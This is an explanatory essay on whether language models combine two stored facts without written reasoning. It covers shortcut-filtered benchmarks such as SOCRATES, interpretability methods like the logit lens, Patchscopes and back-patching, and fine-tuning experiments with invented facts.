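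A common subset has drawbacks too. The weakest model determines its size, and a very weak one can leave almost no questions to compare. The remaining questions are mostly about well-known facts, for which the composed answer is also more likely to have appeared in a model's training text. Reporting each model's result on all the questions whose individual facts it knows is useful as well, because people want larger models partly for their ability on obscure facts.

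Another approach is to write questions from facts that every model should know. Greenblatt did roughly this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. When a model recalls nearly all of these facts, its accuracy and its latent composability are almost equal.

### Removing chance answers

Some right answers are lucky. A model asked for the capital of the country that contains a certain national park might know that the question wants a capital, fail to work out the country, and say "Washington, D.C." For Mount Rainier it would be right. The correction for coin-tossing on comparison questions extends to any rate of lucky guesses. If a model really composes a share c of the questions whose facts it knows and guesses correctly on a share g of the others, the share it gets right is

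s = c + (1 − c)g, so c = (s − g)/(1 − g)

If observed latent composability is 25% and the guess rate is 10%, the model actually composes the facts in about 17% of cases, so the true gap is wider than the measured one.

Guessing can also make a changing gap look nearly constant. For example, if guesses succeed 20% of the time, a small model that composes 5% of its known questions gets 24% right, and a larger model that composes 10% gets 28% right. The measured gap falls only from 76% to 72%, although the larger model composes twice as often.

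The difficulty is finding g. Using an invented set of facts, Balesni and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to the right answers with the probability it assigned to the same answers shuffled among the questions. If the two are about equal, the model is doing no better than picking an answer of the right type. This check doesn't catch a model that has learned to associate a song directly with its singer's mother. Some of Press and colleagues' questions could be answered with this kind of shortcut.

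## Shortcuts: right answers that need no composition

A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands will answer "Paris". If it also knows that the tower is in France and that Paris is France's capital, the gap calculation counts this as successfully combining the two facts. But the model may have used neither. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and many documents mention the two together, so a model that has learned only this association gives the same answer without representing France.

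A shortcut is a route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity. Correcting for lucky guesses doesn't remove shortcuts because an association, unlike a lucky guess, produces the same right answer every time.

### Four routes around the bridge entity

A model can answer the Eiffel Tower question through head–answer association, which it learns because the head entity and the answer entity often appear in the same text. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a question about the primary language of the country where Machu Picchu is. They expect a model to answer that one by first identifying Peru, then recalling that its primary language is Spanish. Association could also help here, though, since articles about Machu Picchu tend to mention the Spanish conquest.

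Some evidence suggests that these associations sit in identifiable places in the network. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models handle multi-step questions, describes 2024 work by Ju and colleagues on editing the facts in a trained model. When an edit to one fact failed to carry over to composed answers, it was often because "shortcut neurons" linked the first entity directly to the last, so the model answered without using the edited fact.

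An association can also produce wrong answers. In their 2024 study of direct answering, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. A model that merely links an American film star with the United States gets this right. But the same association gives the wrong country for Emma Stone, another American film star, who was born in 1988, when the Games were in Seoul. Wrong answers like this can reveal a shortcut that isn't apparent when the model answers correctly.

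A model could also guess the answer to the Johansson question from the relation alone. The United States has hosted four of the 30 Summer Games held up to 2024, more than any other country. If the birth years were spread evenly over the Games, a model that ignored the name and always answered "United States" would be right about 13% of the time.

Sometimes a name in the question contains part of the answer. "Who founded the company that makes the Ford Mustang?" has two hops, from the car to the Ford Motor Company and from the company to Henry Ford, but a model can copy "Ford" from the question and add the most likely first name. It can do this without knowing who founded the company or that the Mustang is a car.

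The last kind of shortcut is a description so common that it works as a name, such as Greenblatt's example "17th US president". A model asked for that president's birthday only has to look up Andrew Johnson's, so a question that appears to need two hops needs only one.

Liu and colleagues say a model has taken a shortcut when it answers the composed question correctly despite getting at least one of the separate facts wrong. This is a good warning sign, but the gap calculation already discards those questions. Shortcuts distort the gap when a model knows both facts but still relies on the association, and its answers don't show when this happens. Liu and colleagues' experiments on the network's internals suggest that direct recall of the answer matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. If so, shortcuts inflate some models' scores more than others', and a ranking of models by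 composability can partly reflect how much they rely on association.

### Two ways to look for shortcuts

Researchers can search the training text for documents that mention both the head and the answer. If they find some, the model had a chance to learn the association. It may not have learned it, though, or may not use the association when it could also answer by composition.

Researchers can also delete part of a question and see whether the model still answers correctly. If it still answers "Paris" when the country is removed, leaving "the capital city of the Eiffel Tower is", it evidently doesn't need the middle step of identifying the country. This tests the model directly, without access to its training text. But the model might still use that step when the question mentions the country.

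Yang, Sun and colleagues took the second approach with two-hop questions about landmarks, films, companies and famous people. They reworded the questions and masked the head or one of the relations to find cases that a model could answer by association. They counted a question as latent reasoning only if it passed the shortcut checks and had a single right answer, and the model named the bridge entity when it wrote out its reasoning. For Llama 2 7B (2023), 1,878 of 4,728 questions fell into the shortcut group and 328 into the latent group. The other 2,522 met neither definition.

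| Model | Shortcut cases | Latent cases | Latent share of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 1,878 | 328 | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B (2023) | 2,246 | 543 | 19% |
| Pythia 6.9B (2023) | 574 | 87 | 13% |
| Pythia 12B (2023) | 686 | 102 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (2025) | 1,725 | 357 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B (2025) | 1,758 | 462 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (2025) | 1,930 | 523 | 21% |

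In all of these models, shortcut cases outnumber latent cases by roughly four to one or more. The latent share rises slightly with size among the Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and stays flat for Pythia. These shares don't measure how often the models compose in general, because the latent group had to meet stricter conditions, which makes it smaller, and questions about the Eiffel Tower and Bill Gates are especially rich in ready-made associations. The check on written reasoning is also weak evidence about direct answers, since a model that names France when it writes out its steps may still not use France when it answers directly.

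### SOCRATES: a test built to exclude shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues combined the two approaches in SOCRATES, loosely short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They first chose relations that left few chances to guess or to copy the answer from a name. Then they searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose head and answer appeared together in any of them. To catch the remaining guesses, they used ablated prompts, which are versions of a question with a part missing. If a model still completes "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of" with "United States" when the prompt leaves out Johansson and her birth year, its right answer to the full question doesn't show that it combined the facts.

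The document filter is so strict that it removes a question even if the only document containing both names is a long list where they appear pages apart. It would almost certainly remove the Johansson question, which opens the paper's abstract.

The filter is too lenient in another respect. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so for GPT-4o and Claude the 4.8 billion documents are only a proxy for it. A search for names can also miss pairs that appear under other names or in other languages. The filter makes a head–answer association unlikely, which is a considerable improvement over earlier tests, but it can't rule one out.

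Yang, Kassner and colleagues also applied their check to Compositional Celebrities, the questions that Press's team wrote for the GPT-3 study, and found that 85.3% of them were open to head–answer shortcuts. When they left out the safeguards, models' measured latent composability was about three times higher.

Some of GPT-3's right answers were probably associations, so its real compositionality gap was probably wider than Press's team measured. Larger models should pick up more associations, which would narrow the measured gap even if they got no better at composing. The measured gap stayed flat despite this, which on its own would favour the view that size doesn't improve composition. But the larger models were also tested on harder questions, which would widen the measured gap. The two effects may or may not cancel out, so the flat gap is weak evidence about whether larger models compose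 better.

### What the 41 models could do

The finished test has 7,232 cases covering 17 relation types, and Yang, Kassner and colleagues ran it on 41 models. When answering directly, GPT-4o (2024) combined the facts in only 7.6% of the cases where it knew both, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) did so in 8.4%. GPT-4o reached 92.8% with written reasoning, so its low direct score was not caused by missing knowledge or by confusion over the composed wording.

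The average hides an enormous difference between questions whose bridge entity is a country and questions whose bridge entity is a year:

| Latent composability, direct answering | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 5.7% | 6.7% |

On country questions, these models scored close to GPT-4o's overall score with written steps. Their failure on year questions therefore isn't due to a general inability to do two lookups in one pass, since that would have made them fail on country questions too.

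They also tested OLMo 7B, an open model from 2024, at several points during its initial training, and found that latent composition emerged along the way. The developers had not taught it as a separate skill, so training on ordinary text must be enough to produce it, at least for some types of question. OLMo is also a better subject for this kind of test than GPT-4o, because its training text is public and researchers can search it for shortcuts.

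### The overall score is mostly a score for years

By the SOCRATES paper's own count, 6,975 of the 7,232 cases have a year as the bridge entity. That is 96.4% of the test. No more than 166 cases, or 2.3%, have a country. Weighting GPT-4o's two scores by these shares gives

0.964 × 5.7% + 0.023 × 84.5% ≈ 7.4%

which is almost the whole of its 7.6%. The same sum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes to 8.4%, matching its overall score. (The match is only approximate, because composability counts just the questions whose separate facts a model knows, and the proportions shift a little from model to model.) If half the questions had been about countries and half about years, GPT-4o would have scored about 45% with exactly the same abilities.

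Neither 7.6% nor 45% is a sensible summary of how often GPT-4o composes facts in the study, because nobody knows what mix of bridge entities people's real questions have. The figures for each type of bridge entity are more useful.

The country scores come from only 166 questions. At that sample size, a score of 84.5% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on countries could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the questions aren't independent. If ten people in the test come from the same country and each question asks for the same attribute, all ten answers depend on the same second fact. The contrast with years is still far too large to be explained by sampling error.

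The imbalance also makes the overall score a poor guide to the effect of model size. If a small model and a large model both scored 5.7% on years, but the small one failed every country question and the large one answered 84.5% of them correctly, their overall scores would differ by less than two percentage points. Any comparison of large and small models on SOCRATES therefore has to look at each type of bridge entity separately, and the country sample is too small to detect modest improvements.

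The filter itself probably caused much of the imbalance. Year questions are easy to produce in large numbers because any person with a known birth year can be paired with any annual event. The winner of some prize in 1957 rarely appears in the same document as an unrelated person born that year. Country questions ask for things like a capital or a language, which appear in the same documents as many of the country's people, so a strict co-occurrence rule removes far more of them.

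Results are also uneven on other tests. Balesni and colleagues gave 19 models from 2024 and 2025 two-hop questions about real people, companies and works, drawn from a collection of 71,569. They discarded the questions that a model could answer with the head entity or the first relation missing. Many of the models scored zero in most categories when answering directly, but with written reasoning, most models answered some questions correctly in at least half of the categories. An average across these categories therefore depends mainly on which ones the test includes.

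### Why countries are easier than years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues found traces of the bridge entity inside the models more often on the types of question with higher composability. This fits the idea that the models were using the country as an intermediate step. But it doesn't explain why a network forms "France" on the way to an answer more readily than "1984". The explanation that follows is conjecture.

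Working out a person's country helps a model predict many things in its training text, such as the language of a quotation, the team someone plays for, the currency of a salary and the politicians in the next paragraph. There are only about 200 countries, and the text often mentions each one alongside its capital, language and leaders. A birth year is rarely as useful. Knowing that someone was born in 1984 hardly ever helps to predict who won a prize that year, so training puts little pressure on the network to carry the year forward and use it to look up another fact. A year is also linked to thousands of unrelated events, and the network has to select one of them.

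Some shortcuts may survive in the country questions. The filter checks whether a particular person and a particular answer share a document, but not whether people with Italian-sounding names tend to share documents with Italian things. A model could guess a plausible language or capital from the sound of a name without knowing where the person was born, and ablated prompts would catch only some of these cases. One way to test this is to ask about people whose names and countries don't match, such as Argentines with Italian surnames. If composability on countries stayed near 80% for them, guessing from names would be an unlikely explanation.

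Even then, a model that guessed "Italy" from the name and then used "Italy" to get to "Rome" would be doing a sort of composition, since only the first hop would be a guess.

### Safeguards can hide an ability

*Opening the Black Box* concludes from the threefold drop that much of models' apparent reasoning ability is illusory. Part of it surely is, but the filter also tends to remove questions about famous people and places, because famous names appear in more documents and so appear together more often. Models recall facts about famous things more reliably and may well combine them more easily too, so the remaining questions are harder for reasons besides the missing shortcuts.

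Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions, and that the head and answer share a document for 600 of them.

| | 600 questions with shared documents | 400 questions without | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by composing | 120 (20%) | 40 (10%) | 160 (16%) |
| Right by shortcut only | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Measured score | 260 (43%) | 40 (10%) | 300 (30%) |

The model scores 30% on a test without safeguards and 10% on a test restricted to the 400 clean questions, a threefold drop. But it really composes 16% of the time, so 14 of the 20 points lost were shortcuts and the other six came from losing the easier questions. With different numbers, either cause could account for more of the drop, and the size of the drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

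Discarding every question that a model can guess has a similar side effect, because it may also discard evidence that the model can compose some of the answers. This lowers the score if the answers to guessable questions are easier to compose than others, and is otherwise harmless.

Balesni and colleagues call a right answer reached without composition a spurious success, and a failure that understates a model's ability a spurious failure. They warn that artificial tests can cause spurious failures as easily as loosely controlled tests cause spurious successes. Invented facts, for example, rule out shortcuts, but models that fail to combine two invented facts can succeed when one of the two is real. Neither the low score nor the high one therefore measures a model's general ability to combine facts.

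Another option is to write questions that are hard to answer by shortcuts, as Greenblatt did by choosing unrelated facts with many possible answers. This avoids the need for a filter that would drop most questions about famous things, such as the atomic number of an element or the state motto of a US state. But he has no search of the training text to show that shortcuts are absent, so he has to rely on judgement about which facts are unrelated.

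All of these precautions weaken over time. Once someone publishes a composed question with its answer, the head and the answer share a document, and models trained on that document can learn the association. Greenblatt took his datasets out of his public code for this reason and asked readers not to post them. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post from September 2026, likewise leaves the worked answers out of the copy on the forum LessWrong so that models won't train on them. The post reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) is much better than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at composed questions without written reasoning. Its examples were selected to be instructive, so they can't be used to estimate average performance, but they are enough to show that the 2024 SOCRATES scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not a limit on current models. Anyone who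 runs SOCRATES on a 2026 model will also need a new search, since documents collected by 2024 can't show which heads and answers have appeared together since.

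## What happens inside the network when a model answers directly

Even a strict filter can't rule out shortcuts, so researchers have also looked inside networks for signs that a model represents and uses the bridge entity while answering directly.

### The expected route

In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the description of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, ends with the song's title. Each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the model can't identify Stevie Wonder before the title's last token. If the model composes the two facts, the expected route has two stages. First, in the lower layers, the vector at the title's last token comes to represent Stevie Wonder. Attention then carries this information to the prompt's last token, "is", where the model predicts the next word, and higher layers use it together with "mother" to retrieve Lula.

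If this account is right, researchers should be able to read the bridge entity's name at the end of its description, in fairly low layers, and the answer at the last token, in higher layers. If they swap the bridge entity for another one inside the network, the answer should change to match.

Finding both names in the right places shows only that the information is present. A model might represent Stevie Wonder whenever "Superstition" appears, even in a question about the song's length, and still reach "Lula" through a direct association with the song. Swapping the bridge entity tests whether the answer causally depends on it.

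### Reading a vector and changing it

The simplest way to read a vector from the middle of the network is the logit lens. It skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the model's last step, which turns a vector into a probability for every token:

logit lens(h) = W × norm(h)

Here h is the vector, norm rescales it, and W is the grid of weights that converts vectors into token scores. As *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, points out, this shows which token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. In its example, the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and one would look for "spider" in the middle layers. The logit lens shows only single tokens, and it often misses information in the lower layers, where vectors are not yet in the form that the last step expects.

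Patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Researchers save the vector at a chosen token and layer, then run the model again with the saved vector in place of the one it computes there. Any change in the output must come from the inserted vector.

Patching can also be used to read what a vector contains. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used a method called Patchscopes, which starts with a prompt made up of short descriptions of well-known things, such as Syria and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, "x". The saved vector replaces the vector for "x", and the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the saved vector represents, such as John Lennon. This method gives whole names and works on lower layers than the logit lens does, but it still shows only what a vector contains, because the description comes from a separate run.

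### TwoHopFact: is the bridge there, and does it help?

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues searched for the two-stage route in the Llama 2 models (2023), which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". Each two-hop prompt is paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

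For the first hop, they defined an entity recall score, the logarithm of the probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name ("Stevie") at the last token of its description. If the model identifies the singer, the score for "Stevie" should be higher with "the singer of 'Superstition'" than with "the singer of 'Thriller'". They also compared the original prompt with one that keeps the song but changes the relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". This comparison is more demanding because an association between the song and Stevie Wonder would raise the score for both prompts.

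For the second hop they defined a consistency score, which measures how closely the model's answer to the two-hop prompt matches its answer to the one-hop prompt. Both answers are sets of probabilities over all tokens, p2 and p1, and the score is

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

where H is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. A higher score means more similar answers. The score works even when the model is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is, because it compares the model with itself and not with the truth.

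Yang and colleagues then shifted the vector at the end of the description in the direction that most increases the entity recall score and checked whether consistency also rose. If the model uses its representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, strengthening that representation should make the two answers more similar.

| Share of prompts, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
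| Bridge score higher with the right song than another | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Bridge score higher with the right relation than another | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Strengthening the bridge raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

They found evidence for the first hop in about 70% of cases, for the second in about 60%, and for both together in about 40%, compared with 25% if each hop were a coin toss. Evidence for the first hop grew with model size but evidence for the second didn't, which they suggest could be why the compositionality gap stayed flat in GPT-3.

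The figures are less impressive than they look, because chance is so high. The same correction for coin-tossing as on comparison questions cuts the 7-billion-weight model's 71% to 42% and its 64% to 28%. The joint result adds little. Two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed 45% of the time, and the model managed 46%. (The best layers differ between tests, so this is only a rough comparison.)

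Only the second-hop test is causal, and it is weak. It uses a vanishingly small nudge and records only the direction of the effect, so bringing the two answers slightly closer counts as much as making them nearly identical. It also covers only one route through one layer at a time. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could use the bridge entity in other ways, which would make their figures too low.

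Averages also hide large differences between types of question. Yang and colleagues counted a type as strong evidence if both hops succeeded on more than 64% of its prompts, the rate expected if each hop succeeds 80% of the time. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed when the researchers changed the head entity, and 9 passed when they changed the relation. One type that passed at every model size asks for the national anthem of a country that the prompt only describes. Its bridge entity is a country, as in the SOCRATES questions on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best.

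### Hopping too late

In the smallest Llama 2 model, the bridge entity appeared most often in the last layer, where no layers remain to use it. Biran and colleagues found it much earlier in the same model, around layer 9 of 32. Much of the difference probably comes from the tools, since Patchscopes can detect names in earlier layers where the logit lens misses them.

Biran and colleagues started from 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families (2023 and 2024). They removed prompts that a model could answer without the head entity or without the first relation. For each model, they collected a few hundred prompts it got right and a few hundred it got wrong despite answering the two questions correctly when asked separately. These wrong answers are examples of the compositionality gap.

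Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the end of the description in 46–75% of the correct cases, depending on the model. It misses some entities that the model represents, since it found the answer at the last token in only 71–86% of these cases, even though the model went on to produce it. In the wrong cases, it still decoded the bridge entity 41–78% of the time, so many failures happened after the model had identified a bridge entity such as John Lennon. It even decoded the right answer, such as Yoko Ono, at the last token in 33–65% of the wrong cases.

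To test whether information moves from the description to the last token, researchers used attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to another. They blocked the last token from attending to the end of the description over seven consecutive layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two methods of reading the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of the three methods found a transfer in 71–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. Knockout gives causal evidence, but only that the model needed some information from the end of the description, which may not have been the bridge entity.

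The timing in Llama 3 8B (2024), which has 32 layers, illustrates their explanation of the failures:

| Average layer at which each event first shows | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the end of its description | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information reaches the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer entity readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The events came in the expected order when the model was right, but when it was wrong, the bridge entity formed only after information had already started to move. By the time the network could look up Lennon's wife, the remaining layers might not store that fact. Zhang and colleagues found a related mismatch between lower and upper layers in a small network they trained from scratch.

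The other five models fit this pattern less well. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in wrong cases than in correct ones, and in Llama 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers. The comparison of transfer times also isn't quite fair, because a knockout counted in correct cases only if the model lost the right answer, but in wrong cases any change to its text counted. This looser standard will tend to make transfers appear earlier in wrong cases.

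Back-patching tests this more directly. Biran and colleagues saved a vector from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same token in a lower layer. This lets the network use its lower layers again with the bridge entity already identified. (Looped transformers do something similar by design.) If the model failed because it identified Lennon too late, back-patching should help it answer correctly.

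At least one back-patch produced the right answer in 32–66% of the cases the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the token patched. In all four Llama models, patching the last token worked slightly better than patching the end of the description, which may mean that failures more often arise at the last token.

This is causal evidence that many models contained the information they needed and would have answered correctly if more layers, or different ones, had followed. But a repair counted if *any* combination of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to choose a higher layer and a lower one, and some of them might produce the right name by luck. Comparing the repair rate with that of equally many arbitrary changes would show how much luck contributes. Back-patching could also preserve every answer that was already right, but this means little because any combination counted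 there too, and a patch between neighbouring layers often changes almost nothing. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical fix, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose, and they think written reasoning would work far better.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Even in the correct cases, Biran and colleagues found that three of the six models had a readable answer at the last token in an earlier layer, on average, than a readable bridge entity there. If Yoko Ono appears at that token before John Lennon does, the model can't have worked out her name from his at that token, but it might still have used Lennon's representation at the end of the description.

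Liu and colleagues looked at this problem in longer chains. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J (2021), which has 6 billion weights, and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two to four hops that the models answered correctly. They found the first layer where they could read the first bridge entity at the end of the head entity's name, and the first layer where they could read the final answer at the last token. Under the two-stage account, the bridge should always be readable at an earlier layer than the answer. They call the reverse order layer-order inversion.

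| Llama 3 8B | Questions where both names were readable | Answer appeared before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 258 | 37% |
| Three hops | 185 | 46% |
| Four hops | 116 | 70% |

A model can't use information before it exists. If a four-hop answer is readable at layer 4 and the first bridge entity appears only at layer 6, that early trace of the answer didn't come from following the chain through that bridge. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers raise the probability of many associated names at once, at several tokens, and that attention in the higher layers picks out the relevant one. In their account, a model's final probability for the answer is a sum over routes. For a two-hop question, leaving out the minor routes, this comes to

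P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(bridge | head) × P(answer | bridge) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct)

where P(chain) and P(direct) are the weights on going through the bridge entity and on recalling the answer directly. The model then doesn't have to choose between composition and a shortcut, and a clear two-stage pattern appears when the chain happens to be the strongest route. They don't estimate the separate terms, so the formula organises the findings but doesn't test them.

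On this account, back-patching, which inserts a higher layer's vector into a lower layer, may work by strengthening the early traces of the answer rather than by giving the model a second chance at a missed lookup. The published repair rates fit either explanation.

Inversion is weaker evidence against the two-stage account than the 70% suggests. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared first in 57% of cases, the answer appeared first in 37%, and the rest were ties. On average, the bridge appeared around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10, as expected. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average at every length. Even in Llama 3 8B, the average gap on four-hop questions shrank to 0.2 layers when Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs closest in meaning to the question.

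They applied that filter because Patchscopes can produce names by accident, especially common ones such as countries and cities. Biran and colleagues, whose settings Liu and colleagues followed, inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt and generated three texts each time. In a 32-layer model that makes 96 texts per vector, and a single text that names the right entity counts as a hit. Accidental hits can distort a measure that records the *first* layer with a hit, and they are much more likely for an answer such as "Europe" than for a particular singer.

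A causal test better shows whether the early answer matters. Liu and colleagues ran each question with random noise added to the vector for the head entity and saved the resulting vectors. They then ran the question normally, inserted one damaged vector at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to the lower layers at the last few tokens did more harm than damage at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, damage in the same place did much less harm than damage at the head entity.

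So the early traces of the answer seem to influence the older and weaker model. They are also readable in Llama 3 8B, where Liu and colleagues measured the inversion rates, but they don't seem to matter much there. The results undermine the idea that a model always completes one hop before beginning the next, but Llama 3 8B could still have used the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both models are small and don't claim that the pattern holds at every size.

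Khandelwal and Pavlick also found more than one mechanism. On some tasks, they could read the bridge entity partway through the computation. On others, they found no detectable sign of it, and the model seemed to go directly to the answer. This direct mechanism dominated when a similar shift in the model's space of word vectors leads from each head entity to its answer. A network can learn such a shift without storing the intermediate step. However, if a bridge entity was present but their method missed it, they would have counted it as absent.

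### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single question in much more detail. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the company released in October 2024. It correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The bridge entity is Texas.

Researchers have studied how models answer directly using circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A network's units are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a substitute for the network's feedforward parts, made of "features" that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Only about a hundred features are active per token. For a given prompt, researchers draw a graph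 with an arrow wherever one feature increases or decreases another, remove the features and arrows that matter least, and group similar features by hand. An error term corrects for the substitute's mistakes on that prompt.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route and the shortcut were both active.

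The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

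The researchers then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is much stronger evidence than reading "Texas" from a vector. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a Dallas–Austin association would have kept answering "Austin". The result shows that the second lookup can find the capital of whatever state is represented in the middle of the network. It doesn't show how much the two-step route contributes when the network runs without intervention. The researchers set the suppressed features to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is a bigger change than setting them to zero, and some swaps involving places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

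The test also covers only one case, a geographical question of the kind models handle best. Lindsey and colleagues call such examples existence proofs and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The Dallas prompt is one of the successes, so it doesn't show how often Claude combines facts this way. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the last token but not why attention moved it there. This leaves the transfer between the two lookups partly unexplained.

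More recent causal evidence covers more than one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a set of internal patterns in Claude called the J-space. These patterns carry the intermediate steps when Claude reasons silently, although they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. Once "France" is active there, the model can retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. Composition needs a bridge entity to work this way, as one representation that many different second lookups can use. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost the more complex abilities. Recalling one fact evidently doesn't depend on the J-space, so a model could know both facts needed to answer a composed question and still fail if the bridge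 entity never became active there.

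## Teaching a trained model new facts and asking it to combine them

No filter can exclude every shortcut from questions about real people and places, so some researchers invent the facts. If a researcher makes up a woman, her husband and the city where he was born, no web page links the woman to the city. The researcher then teaches a trained model each fact in a separate document by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small amount of new text. If the model can then name the city immediately, more often than chance, it must have connected the woman to the city through her husband.

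### The invented couples

Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), which they revised in 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They made up 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

For 450 triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the composed question, which was answered once directly and once with written reasoning. These examples encouraged the model to learn a general way of combining facts. For the other 243 triplets, the training data contained only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the composed questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set came to 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question–answer pairs.

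Four models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the single facts in training and answered most of the held-out composed questions correctly when they could write out their reasoning. GPT-4o did worse at this than GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. All four stayed at chance when they had to answer directly.

A model may come to favour the right city without ranking it first, and accuracy doesn't show this partial learning. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check the probabilities. Throughout training, both models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers. Removing the composed examples from Llama's training made no difference to its direct answers. Balesni and colleagues named this total failure the "two-hop curse", after the "reversal curse",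 which is models' failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B".

### Two repairs that failed

One possible cause is that the network stored the birthplaces in lower layers than the spouses, so the second lookup came too late. If storage order were the only problem, the model should still have succeeded about 50% of the time, because two facts stored in random layers are in the right order in about half of all pairs. Balesni and colleagues expected this result, but the model performed only at chance level, far from 50%.

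Researchers trained Llama 3 in stages, changing only some of the layers in each stage, to put facts about spouses in lower layers than facts about birthplaces. The right answers became slightly more probable, but the model remained close to chance. Training in stages also made it worse at single facts and at written reasoning.

They also tried to make the network form the bridge entity. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text, and they added a second term to it:

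loss = L(text) + c × L(bridge)

L(bridge) is small when the vector in the middle of the network represents Hay, and c sets how much this term counts. One version used the logit lens to check whether the vector would produce the token "Hay". Another compared the vector with the one the network uses for "Hay" as an input word. The extra term fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the held-out questions, where the answers also stayed poor. The model had apparently memorised which bridge went with which training question.

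Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this repair was also incomplete by design. It rewarded the model for representing Hay, but not directly for using that representation to look up a birthplace.

### Where taught facts do combine

The same models could combine invented facts in easier conditions. Llama 3 8B scored above zero when the prompt stated the facts, or when each training document contained both facts about a couple, the spouse first and then the birthplace. Adding a sentence or two between the two facts about the couple's heights and love of climbing hardly changed accuracy. Listing three other couples in the same document lowered accuracy, and listing ten reduced it to chance, although the model still gave the right answers a higher probability than random ones.

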